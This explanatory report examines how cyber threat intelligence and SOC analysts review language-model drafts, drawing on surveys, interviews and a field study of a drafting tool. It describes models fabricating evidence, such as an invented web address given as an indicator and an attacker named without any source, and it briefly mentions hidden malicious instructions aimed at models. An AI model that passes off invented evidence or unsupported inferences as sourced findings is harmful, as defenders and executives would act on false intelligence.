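# How cyber threat intelligence analysts review AI-written drafts, and when they accept them too easily

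## Threat briefings, AI drafts and the two ways a review can fail

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is analysed information about attackers, their methods and their targets that helps someone decide how to defend an organisation. Analysts usually deliver it as a written briefing for a reader who will act on it. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of the first drafts. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, surveyed 401 security professionals between November 2025 and January 2026. *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45% of organisations use AI in their CTI work, mainly to summarise data and write reports, and that people still check the output.

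A reviewer can accept, edit or reject a draft, and can fail by letting an error reach the reader or by discarding sound work. The public worries mostly about the errors, but both failures do harm, and a team that tracks only one will misjudge its reviewers.

### Who writes a briefing and who reads it

Security software can directly load a raw feed of technical indicators, such as a list of suspicious IP addresses, but a briefing requires someone to work out what such information means for a particular reader. Purdue cyberTAP's *What is Cyber Threat Intelligence?* (2021), an explainer from a Purdue University security programme, gives the example of a list of "bad" addresses, some of which may belong to legal adult websites. A middle school will block those, but a Las Vegas hotel might not.

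Incident responders read threat briefings to learn which traces to look for, managers to learn which threats dominate and what staff and tools they need, and executives to decide where to put money. The analysts who write the briefings often work in small teams. *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (Brown and Sfakianakis, 2025), which collected 489 responses, found that 62% of organisations have between half a post and four full-time posts for CTI. In a team of that size, the analyst who asks a model for a draft probably often approves it too. Written reports are the main product (80% of respondents use them, up from 62% in 2022), and the share of organisations whose executives help set the questions analysts work on rose from 33% to 52% in a year. So more of these reports now go to people who cannot check the technical content themselves.

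*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the CTI division of a large technology company produces its reports. Software collects articles about attacks. Analysts discard the irrelevant ones, rank the rest, search for further evidence and write a report covering the traces an attacker leaves, the techniques used, a timeline and the countermeasures. Analysts there said one incident typically takes several hours.

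*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a threat-intelligence pipeline in which an analyst picks a collected article from a queue and a language model uses its text to write a complete first report, with a summary, technical details and an impact assessment. Analysts then compare the report with earlier ones and improve it. An analyst may well therefore read the model's account of an attack before reading the evidence for it.

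### What the reviewer should check

Private CTI teams have no common rulebook, but many of their ideas about good practice come from government intelligence. The fullest public statement of those ideas is *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that US intelligence agencies must follow. Reviewers can turn five of its requirements directly into questions to ask about a draft.

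- Which sources support each judgment, and how good are they? The writer should consider a source's age, access, motives and possible bias. A companion directive, the ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers how analysts must cite.
- Which statements report information, and which are the writer's assumptions or inferences?
- How likely is the predicted event, and how much confidence does the evidence justify? "Likely" means a probability of 55–80% in the directive, and "very likely" 80–95%. Confidence is a separate matter: it concerns the quality of the evidence. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.
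- What else could explain the evidence?
- Does the text help this reader, and does it spell out the implications?

National Intelligence University researchers point out that the directive never defined confidence levels, so analysts and agencies use them inconsistently. A reviewer may therefore have no agreed standard for challenging "high confidence" in a model's draft.

Good prose makes reviewing a draft even harder. The Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations* (2016), a guide for financial firms, warned of glossy reports that hide weak content years before language models could write them. Analysts can now get that gloss from a model with almost no effort.

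### One draft, three decisions

Suppose the security director of a hospital group asks about recent ransomware attacks (attacks that lock an organisation's files for ransom), and a model drafts the paragraph below. The attackers, the vendor and the events are fictional.

> Between 3 and 14 November the ransomware group Slate Heron broke into three regional hospital networks through Norvane remote-access devices. Two IP addresses from these intrusions also appear in the group's spring attacks on dental clinics. We assess with high confidence that Slate Heron is very likely to attack more hospitals before the end of the year. Hospitals that use Norvane devices should install the vendor's September update.

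The model worked from three sources: a security firm's account of the hospital intrusions, an older report on Slate Heron, and Norvane's September notice. An analyst who opens them will find that the security firm named no attacker. The model inferred the name from the two shared addresses, which both belong to a hosting company that rents them to anybody. A quick search also turns up a November notice in which Norvane tells customers that the September update did not fix the vulnerability and that they need to install a new update and reset their passwords.

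Both mistakes are realistic. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) lists them among typical failures. Models infer connections that may not exist from indicators that recur across incidents, and outdated advisories conflict with newer ones. Chen and colleagues also found that models wrote coherent accounts of how an attack happened but struggled to identify the attackers' techniques correctly. They tested models from the GPT-4o and o3-mini generation, so current systems should do better on the details.

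If the analyst accepts the draft, the director prepares for the wrong group and installs an update that leaves the hospitals exposed. An edit would keep the dates and the route of entry, and change the rest:

> An unidentified group broke into three regional hospital networks between 3 and 14 November through Norvane remote-access devices. Two IP addresses match ones from Slate Heron's spring attacks, but the hosting company rents them to many customers, so the link is weak. Hospitals that use Norvane devices should install the November update and reset all remote-access passwords.

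Rejecting a draft means discarding the text and writing a new one from the sources. That makes sense when the draft's central claim does not hold up. If the director had asked specifically whether Slate Heron was a danger to the hospitals, little of the draft would be worth keeping.

Some edits change nothing important. An analyst who knows the rule about confidence and likelihood might split the third sentence in two, fix a comma and send the paragraph on. The team's log would record an edited draft, even though every factual error reached the director. It is therefore better to classify an edited draft by whether the error survived than by whether the analyst touched the text. Analysts also accept or reject drafts piece by piece. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) coded what a university security team did with a model's drafts. They had to track the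 content, the verdict and the recommendation separately, because analysts often kept the model's account of the evidence and overruled its conclusion.

### Automation bias and its opposite

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Research on it began long before language models. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied it in aviation, where crews had started to depend on automated warnings and advice. In parallel work on process control, John Lee and Neville Moray ran experiments in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant chose between automatic and manual control, and measured how that choice changed with the operators' trust in the machine.

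A distinction from the aviation research fits briefings well. A commission error means accepting something wrong in the automated output, such as the attribution to Slate Heron. An omission error means missing something because the automated output did not mention it, such as the password reset. An analyst can catch the false attribution by opening the sources the draft cites. But nothing in the draft leads to the November notice, so an analyst who checked every citation would still miss it and leave the hospitals' passwords unchanged. Finding the notice requires a fresh search.

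Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice because it comes from a machine, even when the advice is sound. While both terms describe tendencies, the behaviour itself is called over-reliance when people accept flawed drafts and under-reliance when they reject sound ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is something people do, distinct from the trust they feel. An analyst who distrusts the model may still approve its draft because the director's meeting starts in ten minutes. Under-reliance can likewise come from overconfidence in one's own skill or from resentment over a past mistake.

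Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. For CTI analysts, the comparable work is the time and effort needed to confirm a claim against its source.

Rubber-stamping means approving a draft without the checking that would have revealed an error. It can go on for months without consequences, because a reviewer who doesn't read the drafts makes no mistakes as long as the drafts are sound.

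### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Two numbers describe a reviewer's reliance:

- the share of flawed drafts that the reviewer accepts (over-reliance), and
- the share of sound drafts that the reviewer rejects (under-reliance).

Most teams can more easily measure a third number, the share of all drafts accepted. Suppose three analysts each accept 70 of the same 100 drafts, of which 70 are sound and 30 are flawed. Asha accepts only the 70 sound ones. Ben accepts 70% of each kind. Carla distrusts fluent writing about subjects she knows and accepts the rest, so she accepts all 30 flawed drafts and only 40 sound ones.

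| Reviewer | Sound drafts accepted (of 70) | Flawed drafts accepted (of 30) | Acceptance rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asha | 70 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 49 | 21 | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Carla | 40 | 30 | 70% | 100% | 43% |

All three have the same acceptance rate. Of the 70 drafts that Ben accepts, 21 are flawed. That is 30%, the same proportion as in the drafts he received, so picking 70 at random would do as well on average. He also rejects 21 good drafts, which somebody then has to rewrite.

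The general relation is short. Let *s* be the share of sound drafts, *O* the over-reliance rate and *U* the under-reliance rate. Then

acceptance rate = *s* × (1 − *U*) + (1 − *s*) × *O*.

With *s* = 0.7, the acceptance rate is 70% whenever 0.3 × *O* equals 0.7 × *U*, so over-reliance could be anywhere from 0 to 100% at that rate. A very high acceptance rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping either, because a reviewer who receives only sound drafts should accept them all.

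Ibrahim and colleagues note that past research often measures reliance on good and bad outputs separately, for much the same reason. This requires knowing which drafts are flawed. Researchers can plant errors or ask an independent expert to redo the work. An ordinary team has neither planted errors nor a second analysis to compare against, and the problem is harder when errors are rare. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found only one system of this kind whose developers had measured its end-to-end rate of fabricated content, which was 4% under favourable conditions. If 4 drafts in 100 were flawed, a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 96 times, and a manager who audited 25 random drafts would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong.

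### Where the evidence comes from

Four kinds of evidence bear on how analysts review drafts. Surveys and interviews record what analysts believe they do. Workplace records show what they filed, usually without an independent judgment of whether the draft was right. Controlled experiments can provide both reliance measures, but the conditions are artificial and the participants are often students. Studies from other professions, such as medicine, are the most numerous but the least similar to CTI work. Few studies observe CTI reviewers directly. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers have studied collection and analysis much more than verification and reporting.

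The well-studied document most similar to a CTI briefing is the report that an analyst writes in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. In the SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, each report closes the ticket for one alert and contains a verdict on whether the activity was malicious, a recommendation, and evidence such as log extracts and screenshots.

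A SOC report covers a single case and is shorter than most briefings, which may combine a dozen sources on several incidents and add a forecast. SOC analysts can often check a claim against their organisation's own logs, but CTI analysts may have to rely on another company's account of an intrusion without access to the underlying data. Analysts can usually find out which laptop contacted a given address, but they may never learn who was behind an attack. The reader of a SOC ticket is often a colleague who knows the same systems and might notice a mistake, whereas the hospital director would have no reason to doubt the name Slate Heron.

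Results from SOCs therefore apply less well to threat intelligence, probably mainly because its claims take longer to verify. An analyst with the right log can settle a question about a laptop in two minutes. In that time, a threat intelligence analyst could barely open the three sources behind the Slate Heron paragraph, and would not yet have searched for the November notice.

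## What analysts say in surveys and interviews

Survey answers show that many CTI teams now use language models to summarise and write, and that even keen users worry about trusting them too much. The answers are much less informative about how analysts review drafts.

### The SANS surveys

The SANS Institute surveys CTI teams every year. In 2025, Brown and Sfakianakis found that more than a third of organisations used AI somewhere in their CTI work. By the following winter the figure was 45%, and according to Flare's *6 Key Findings from the SANS CTI Survey* (2026) another 32% planned to start. Flare sells threat intelligence software and helped sponsor the survey.

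Flare also breaks down the uses: 56% for summarising data and writing reports, 46% for parsing and extracting information, 45% for automating workflows, and 42% through features in vendors' products. These can't be shares of all organisations, since only 45% use AI. If the 56% refers to organisations that already use AI, about a quarter of all organisations use it to summarise data or write reports. If it also includes those that plan to use AI, about 43% do so or plan to.

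Summarising and report writing is also a broad category. It covers an analyst who has a model condense ten vendor reports for her own reading, and one who sends a model's draft to the board, where an error spreads much further. Vendor features raise a different problem, because analysts who use them may well read machine-written summaries they never asked for.

Brown and Sfakianakis's 2025 survey has no figure for how often analysts check what a model wrote. Respondents were asked in which phases of CTI work they used or planned to use AI, and how valuable they found it there. About a quarter rated its value as high for analysis, which includes summarising, but only 11% did so for dissemination, when intelligence is sent to its readers. People who only planned to use AI could also give a rating, so the answers mix experience with expectation. Brown and Sfakianakis advise teams to validate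 any work that AI supports.

The *2026 SANS CTI Survey Report* (2026), published by SOCRadar, another sponsor, gives some support to the SANS Institute's statement that people still check the output. In written comments, respondents consistently stressed that analysts must oversee high-stakes decisions. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because an analyst can sincerely believe in oversight and still approve a draft after a glance.

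Other results from the same survey give some reason to expect such lapses. Lack of time to implement new processes tied as the top barrier to effective CTI, at 44%, and 38% of respondents named burnout as a limit on analysts. The survey also found that 49% of programmes gather no systematic feedback on their effectiveness, so a team could approve a wrong briefing and never hear about it.

### People who produce and share intelligence

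In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much smaller group, closer to the analysts this report covers. The 18 practitioners routinely produce and share CTI and came from five organisations with dedicated threat intelligence teams. Eight had more than five years' experience in cybersecurity. All 18 were given 11 multiple-choice questions, most of which allowed several answers, and could add their own answers.

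To analyse logs and produce intelligence, 15 said they mainly used scripts, 13 worked by hand, 5 used machine learning and 3 used language models. The questionnaire didn't ask about drafting, so these figures don't show how many used a model to write. Twelve of the 18 had trouble finding the resources to produce readable threat reports, and 13 recorded their intelligence as unstructured prose.

Most of them doubted AI. Fourteen lacked confidence that AI systems would carry out sharing tasks correctly, 13 expected them to introduce inaccuracies, and 12 worried that weak controls would lead to breaches of privacy or regulation. Sixteen questioned whether AI could filter raw logs reliably. When asked about the biggest hurdles to using AI at work, 15 chose unreliable output, more than chose any other answer.

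Few respondents had analysed logs with language models, so much of their doubt probably reflects expectation rather than experience. The questions about AI in logs and sharing also asked for people's "primary concerns" and listed several to choose from, which encourages people to report some. The sample was small and not random. Even in a random sample of 18 practitioners, 14 doubters would be compatible with anything from about half to over 90% of the field having doubts.

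Most of the respondents who doubted AI also saw a promising use for it. Of the 18 respondents, 14 lacked confidence that AI would do sharing tasks correctly, and 14 picked finding and masking private information as a promising use of AI in sharing, so at least ten must have given both answers.

The paper's own tests suggest that the doubts are reasonable. Three language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found only 25–31% of the malicious indicators in a set of malware reports. In another test, their output included links that the findings did not support.

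### Interviews in security operations centres

The fullest account of why analysts might check too little comes from SOCs. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026: seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers (who test defences by attacking them) and six managers or chief information security officers (CISOs). All had experience with language models.

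The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average and included tasks on a digital whiteboard. Participants listed possible uses for language models, placed each on a grid by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow, and then argued against it. They also rated five risks the researchers had chosen: fabricated content, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. Two researchers coded each transcript independently. The team also recorded whether participants were describing something they had done or only anticipated.

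Almost all participants said that models helped them summarise threat intelligence, mainly because there is so much of it. One CISO said that processing it all by hand was impossible and that it was hard even to know where to start. Another thought summarising was straightforward for a model because it is a language task. Incident reports were in the same high-impact, high-feasibility part of the grid. Participants find writing them tedious. One engineer's SOC was only testing automated report text at the time of the interview, but the engineer later told the researchers that it was in production.

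Most participants didn't want models to make core security decisions, such as detecting an attack or analysing an incident. They considered writing safer, which is questionable for a threat briefing. While summarising for the Slate Heron draft, the model named an attacker that no source had named. A team that regards report writing as harmless language work could let an analytic judgment through without noticing it.

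About half of the participants blamed fabricated content on missing context, believing that the SOC fails to give the model the right data. Thurner and colleagues caution that SOC experts may misjudge the causes, since they are not experts on language models. An analyst who holds this belief will probably check the model's drafts less carefully once it has good sources, but the model that named Slate Heron did so even though it had the security firm's own account of the intrusions.

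### Why participants feared over-reliance most

In almost all the interviews, over-reliance got the highest rating of the five risks, mainly because it could let a real attack through. An analyst can check and discard a false alarm, but a missed attack may do an organisation far more harm. SOC staff used to complain mostly about false alarms, and one CISO described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

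The ranking covers only the five risks on the researchers' list, so it does not show that over-reliance worries practitioners more than anything else. Without being asked, many of them brought up attacks on the models themselves, such as malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads. The participants were volunteers interested in language models, mostly from Western Europe.

A majority of respondents wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. That makes sense for alerts but much less for briefings, where every speculative claim gives analysts more to check and a false one that slips through misleads the reader.

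Most participants attributed over-reliance to people rather than technical faults. Thurner and colleagues sorted the participants' explanations into seven human factors. The interviews were about SOCs, so the last column of the table, which applies each factor to a CTI team, is only an illustration.

| Human factor | Participants' explanation | What it might look like in a CTI team |
| --- | --- | --- |
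| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about the subject trust automated suggestions more than senior colleagues do | A new analyst doesn't know that hosting companies rent the same address to many customers, so the link to Slate Heron looks solid |
| Familiarisation | Constant use reduces people's ability to check independently | After a year of reading summaries, an analyst struggles to find the key passage in an original report |
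| Normalisation | As trust grows, behaviour drifts towards uncritical acceptance | After fifty sound drafts, the team stops opening the sources |
| Time pressure | Heavy workloads make accepting the output a tempting shortcut | The director's meeting starts in ten minutes |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less capacity for critical evaluation | The last draft of a long shift gets a skim |
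| Presentation bias | Models give coherent explanations even when they are wrong | Exact dates make an unsupported attribution look well researched |
| Identification | People feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI system | An analyst defends a wrong forecast by saying that the model made it |

Senior analysts have the knowledge to spot errors, but years of daily use of AI tools could make them less likely to look. Some participants argued that only experts can reliably find mistakes in a model's output, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that models help junior staff most. One analyst expected skills to erode as people grow used to the tools, an effect other researchers have tried to measure.

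These are the participants' own theories of what goes wrong. The interviews can't show how much each factor contributes, or whether some matter at all.

A few practitioners admitted that they did not always verify a model's output, and they blamed human factors. A SOC manager described how such a habit could form. People use a model in their private lives and it works, then it works for them on the job too, and eventually "they skip the review, because it's easier". The researchers classed this as something the manager anticipated but had not seen.

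### Safeguards described and safeguards used

Participants recommended protections that their own SOCs lacked. Almost all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and passes them to the model to write from, but only one reported using it. Others suggested training a model further on a SOC's own data, but nobody had done so. Almost all agreed that a SOC can easily reduce the risk of leaks by running models on its own servers, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services. One CISO said that employees had forwarded data to private email accounts to put it into ChatGPT.

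The main exception was human review, which participants described as standing practice. One engineer said that experienced colleagues review the model's output and cross-check it by hand. These SOCs therefore depend on human reviewers as their safeguard, which fails when reviewers rely too much on the model, the risk participants rated highest.

Many participants wanted models to show their reasoning and cite sources so that people could verify claims, although citations only help reviewers who open them. Others were sceptical, including an analyst who warned that a model's citations are not always reliable and an engineer who pointed out that a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

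Another engineer argued that over-reliance would not matter if models never made mistakes. That is true, and as models improve, an unread draft becomes less dangerous on average. But reviewers who almost never find an error have less and less reason to look for one, which is how participants explained normalisation.

SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which draws on 444 responses from analysts, administrators and managers, found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have integrated them into a defined workflow. The 79% presumably includes older tools, such as software that flags unusual network traffic, so it does not measure the use of language models. SOCs without a defined workflow for AI have probably not decided who checks its output.

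### How 86% can trust AI while so many worry

*The State of AI + Automation in Threat Intelligence* (Recorded Future, 2025) reports that 86% of security leaders trust AI-generated output, which seems to contradict all this worry. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence and AI tools for working with it. It surveyed more than 520 people for the report with UserEvidence, a company that collects customer feedback for businesses.

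Recorded Future describes its 86% result in two ways. *New Report Sheds Light on the State of AI and Automation* reports that the 86% expressed "high trust", while *Beyond the Hype* reports that they trust the output. The difference could be large if respondents chose from a scale, because "high trust" should mean the top of it, but "trust" might include people who ticked "somewhat". The company also calls the respondents "cybersecurity leaders" in one place and "security executives and analysts" in another, so the figure may not describe leaders alone.

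Not all teams in the survey were ready to hand critical decisions to AI, and some respondents said their teams had generative AI tools but used them little or not at all. The 86% therefore can't mean that nearly everyone would act on a model's output without reading it.

Recorded Future's survey conflicts with the others partly because of who answered it. The smallest organisations in its breakdown had 1,000 to 5,000 employees, whereas about half of the respondents to the 2025 SANS survey worked in organisations with up to 1,000. That might help explain why Recorded Future found that nearly 75% were actively using AI or automation in threat intelligence, compared with the 45% that SANS found later. Recorded Future also counted automation, which covers much more than language models.

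Answers also vary with a person's job, though not always in the same direction. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) describes a survey of 500 security professionals that the research firm Omdia carried out for Rapid7, another security vendor. In the survey, 97% reported positive outcomes, and frontline SOC teams had strong confidence in AI. According to Cyber Daily's *AI wins over security teams, but governance concerns rise among executives* (2026), those who worried were mostly senior, and their concerns were data protection, transparency and accountability. An executive who fears a data leak and an analyst who fears a false attribution would both say they worry about AI, but they would want different remedies.

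People also trust AI with some tasks and not with others. SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,350 security and IT decision-makers. People used language models in 94% of their organisations, yet many respondents were reluctant to let AI make security decisions on its own. These findings are consistent because an analyst can correct a poor summary before anyone else sees it, whereas a system that wrongly disconnects a hospital's server does harm before anyone can correct it. The 14 doubters in the survey by Vasan and colleagues were judging AI on tasks involved in sharing intelligence, such as removing private details from a report, where one oversight can expose a victim.

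Finally, at least ten of those 18 respondents must have felt both trust and worry. Someone who finds the output good most of the time still has good reason to worry about the times it isn't. Earlier studies had found that SOC staff made little use of AI because they considered it unreliable. Many of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed shared that concern but wanted to adopt language models anyway, because competitors and attackers were doing so.

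### What self-report cannot show

These answers don't show how often or how well analysts check drafts. Vasan and colleagues asked 11 questions, none of them about this. Even answers to a direct question would be hard to compare, because people mean different things by checking. Suppose three analysts all say, truthfully, that they verify every draft. One rereads the text for sense, another opens each source it cites, and a third also searches for newer information. In the Slate Heron paragraph, the first would probably catch neither error, the second would catch one, and the third would catch both.

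Analysts also have a motive to overstate how well they check drafts, since checking is part of their job. Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have concealed unauthorised use of language models or exaggerated how thoroughly they validate the output. The researchers promised anonymity and told participants that their security practices would not be evaluated. That should reduce embarrassment, but it doesn't correct faulty memory, and few people can recall how many sources they opened on a given day. The handful of admissions is therefore better read as a minimum.

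Surveys can't measure over-reliance, even if analysts are honest and remember everything, because reviewers who accept a flawed draft normally believe it is sound. Carla, the imaginary reviewer who accepted all 30 flawed drafts, would say in good faith that the drafts she approves are fine. Surveys can't measure under-reliance either, because an analyst who rejects a sound draft usually thinks it is flawed.

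Analysts can judge their own skills differently than outsiders do. In the 2025 SANS survey, for example, only 13% of respondents named limited communication skills as an obstacle to effective CTI. Brown and Sfakianakis, who both teach a course for CTI analysts, found this surprising. They wrote that anecdotal feedback and industry experience indicate that analysts' writing and speaking remain underdeveloped. Their evidence is only anecdotal, so they may be wrong, and a survey alone can't settle the question. That requires examining the reports, which for AI drafts means comparing the model's draft with the version the analyst filed.

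## What happened to AI drafts in working security teams

Banstola and colleagues compared the model's draft with the filed report for 108 tickets in a large university's SOC. Few other studies have followed real drafts through to the filed version.

### A drafting tool built inside the SOC

Two PhD students worked as entry-level analysts in the SOC during about fourteen months of fieldwork, alongside colleagues who were mostly students too. The two found that closing a ticket is mostly copying. For example, when an alert shows that a university computer contacted a suspicious address, the analyst looks up the address's reputation, searches the logs for the computer, finds out who owns it and writes up the result. Deciding whether the activity is malicious takes only a small part of the time.

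The researchers therefore built the Companion, a program that does the lookups and drafts the report but leaves the decision to the analyst. The analyst enters a ticket number, and a language model chooses which system to query, reads the response and repeats this until it can write a report with a verdict, a recommendation and evidence. The Companion ran mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough for a single machine in the SOC, so sensitive data stayed inside the university. The analyst can see each step, ask questions, rerun the investigation with different instructions, or ignore the draft.

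For the last four months, the researchers offered the Companion to other analysts. Managers gave access only to experienced ones, to reduce the risk that someone would miss a mistake, and all of them had worked in the SOC for at least six months. Analysts chose whether to use it and for which tickets. Six used it, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets.

Two researchers compared each draft with the filed report and recorded the changes. On the 78 tickets they used to test their method, they agreed on 2,322 of 2,340 yes-or-no decisions. This agreement shows that the categories were clear, but not whether the filed reports were correct.

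### How draft reuse is calculated

Banstola and colleagues also calculated draft reuse, a similarity score between 0 and 100%, with a measure called the token set ratio from the free software library RapidFuzz. The calculation has three steps:

1. Remove formatting and capital letters from both texts.
2. Reduce each text to its distinct words, and separate the words that both texts contain from those that only one contains.
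3. Compare the resulting lists by how many characters someone would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other, and express the result as a percentage. The software does this in several ways and keeps the highest score.

Word order and repetition therefore don't affect the score. A much shorter text still scores 100% if all its words appear in the other text.

A report written from scratch still scores about 50% for similarity to the AI draft, because both describe the same incident and repeat the same addresses, computer names and alert names. Letters that happen to match inside different words also raise the score. The ten reports that analysts wrote independently had a median of 51.3%, and the 35 they filed verbatim had a median of 99.6%. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the analyst kept half the draft.

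The score also doesn't measure changes in meaning. Suppose an analyst reviewing the Slate Heron draft finds the vendor's newer notice and changes "September update" to "November update". The word "November" already occurs in the first sentence, so the corrected text contains no new words and scores 100%, the same as an unedited draft. Yet the correction determines whether the hospitals install an update that works. Banstola and colleagues partly addressed this problem by recording verdicts and recommendations separately.

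### What analysts kept and what they changed

Median draft reuse was 96.7% and the mean was 85.5%. Reuse was 95% or more in 59 tickets and below 75% in 28. Analysts filed 35 drafts verbatim, discarded the text of 10 and reused part of the other 63. In 20 of those 63, they pasted in nearly the whole draft and changed only its recommendation. Less often they trimmed or condensed the text, or made the verdict less severe.

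Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts rarely edit drafts and usually either take the text or write their own. That is a fair description of how analysts handled the prose, but they kept the model's judgments less often. At least some of the draft's text reached the filed report in 91% of tickets, while its verdict did in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. In 34 tickets, the analyst deleted the recommended action and recommended none.

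| Verdict in the draft | Drafts | Filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious | Recommended action deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

The 69% figure overstates how compliant analysts were, because 38 of the drafts had a benign verdict and so recommended no action that analysts could delete. Analysts deleted the action in 34 of the other 70 drafts, or nearly half. They also changed the verdict in 36 of those 70, but in none of the 38 benign ones.

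In 26 tickets the analyst removed the draft's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. Fifteen of these alerts were about a device using a Cloudflare tunnel, a free service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use such tunnels, but so do students with hobby projects. The analysts knew that this was normal on their campus, but the model had no system it could query to find that out.

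That is a good reason to overrule a draft, but the same edit would be riskier in a threat briefing. Analysts rarely know how common an attacker's behaviour is among a client's own staff or suppliers, and an executive who reads a forecast without its uncertainty has no way to work it out.

In seven tickets, the draft had a malicious verdict and the analyst filed a benign one. Banstola and colleagues count only one of these as a clear error by the model and regard the other six as judgment calls. In the clear error, a computer had contacted a harmless website, and the alert included a link to background information on a piece of password-stealing malware. The model wrote the draft as though that malware were on the computer. In four of the judgment calls, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, which came from addresses with a clean reputation.

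### Did the analysts stay vigilant?

Banstola and colleagues believe their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. In their view, analysts were suspicious of drafts, changed verdicts they disagreed with and noticed mistakes.

In their best example, the model made up a web address and named it as a suspicious indicator in a ticket about a Cloudflare tunnel. The address had the right form for such a tunnel, but it wasn't in the alert or in anything the Companion's lookups had returned. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a genuine finding. The analyst found out it was made up by asking the Companion where it had come from.

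There is other evidence that analysts did real work. In 12 tickets they added details by hand that the Companion had failed to find, such as the owner of a device. In 51, nearly half the tickets, they attached at least one screenshot of their own, so someone seems to have consulted a source independently.

But nobody reinvestigated the study's alerts to find out which reports were right, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts can't serve as independent judges because they had read the model's reasoning. If an analyst accepted an error by the model, the records would show the two in agreement. The clear errors that the study describes are mostly ones an analyst had already questioned or overruled, which helps explain why analysts appear to have caught them.

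The researchers had one way to find errors that analysts had missed. The Companion stores everything its lookups return, so they could record any evidence in a draft that hadn't come from a lookup. They found one case in 108 tickets. Fabricated evidence was therefore probably rare, but this check wouldn't catch a wrong conclusion drawn from real evidence or an attack the model never looked for.

Of the 36 verdicts that analysts changed, 34 became less severe. A careful analyst who knows that most alerts are harmless would make many such changes, but so would a hurried one, because a benign verdict ends the work and a malicious one creates more. The two would differ mainly on drafts that wrongly called an attack benign, which a careful analyst should sometimes catch. The analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts in the drafts. Perhaps all 38 were correct, but then the study didn't test whether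 analysts would catch a missed attack, which SOC staff told Thurner and colleagues was the failure they feared most.

Analysts often spent little time on a ticket. One analyst, who handled 39 tickets, took a median of 7.6 minutes from loading a ticket to closing it, including the time the Companion spent writing the draft. That may be enough for a familiar alert, but it may leave no time for an independent search. Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message in only 17 tickets. Asking where a claim came from exposed the fabrication, but the researchers recorded only one message in which an analyst asked the Companion to explain its source or method.

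The conditions also favoured vigilance. The analysts were experienced volunteers who knew that the tool was experimental and that researchers could read their conversations with it. Management had not approved the Companion for official use, and Banstola and colleagues wonder whether approval would change analysts' trust in it. By the end of the study, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

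The records suggest that experienced analysts did not simply follow the model when its verdict was alarming or undecided. It remains unclear whether they would have noticed a reassuring draft that was wrong, or how novices would have reviewed the same drafts.

### What made analysts accept more of a draft

The Companion's first drafts gave lookup results as text. The results were correct, but analysts wouldn't accept them, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. When analysts wrote their own reports, they attached screenshots from sources such as VirusTotal, a website that collects security companies' verdicts on files and addresses. In late May, the researchers therefore added software that opens the web page behind each lookup and puts an image of it in the draft. The language model can't produce these images, so an analyst can confirm a result at a glance instead of repeating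 the query.

Median draft reuse was 50.0% before the change and 96.7% after it. But only three tickets came before the change, so the earlier median is one ticket's score, and Banstola and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive. The growth in use is somewhat better evidence. Analysts barely used the Companion in its first four weeks, but in the last four they used it for 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. The screenshots were not the only change, however. The researchers also revised the tool's standard instructions in July, analysts wrote their own instructions, and some of the most enthusiastic users worked more shifts in some weeks than in others.

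Of the 105 tickets with screenshots, analysts kept all the images in 78 and some in another 17. They may have kept them without examining them, because people who read SOC reports expect screenshots. A genuine image can also accompany a false conclusion. The password-stealing malware in the mistaken draft had a real page on VirusTotal, but nothing connected it to the computer in the ticket. Screenshots for the Slate Heron draft would correctly show the same two addresses in both sets of attacks, but the attribution would still be wrong. A team that requires attached evidence for approval would still need someone to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

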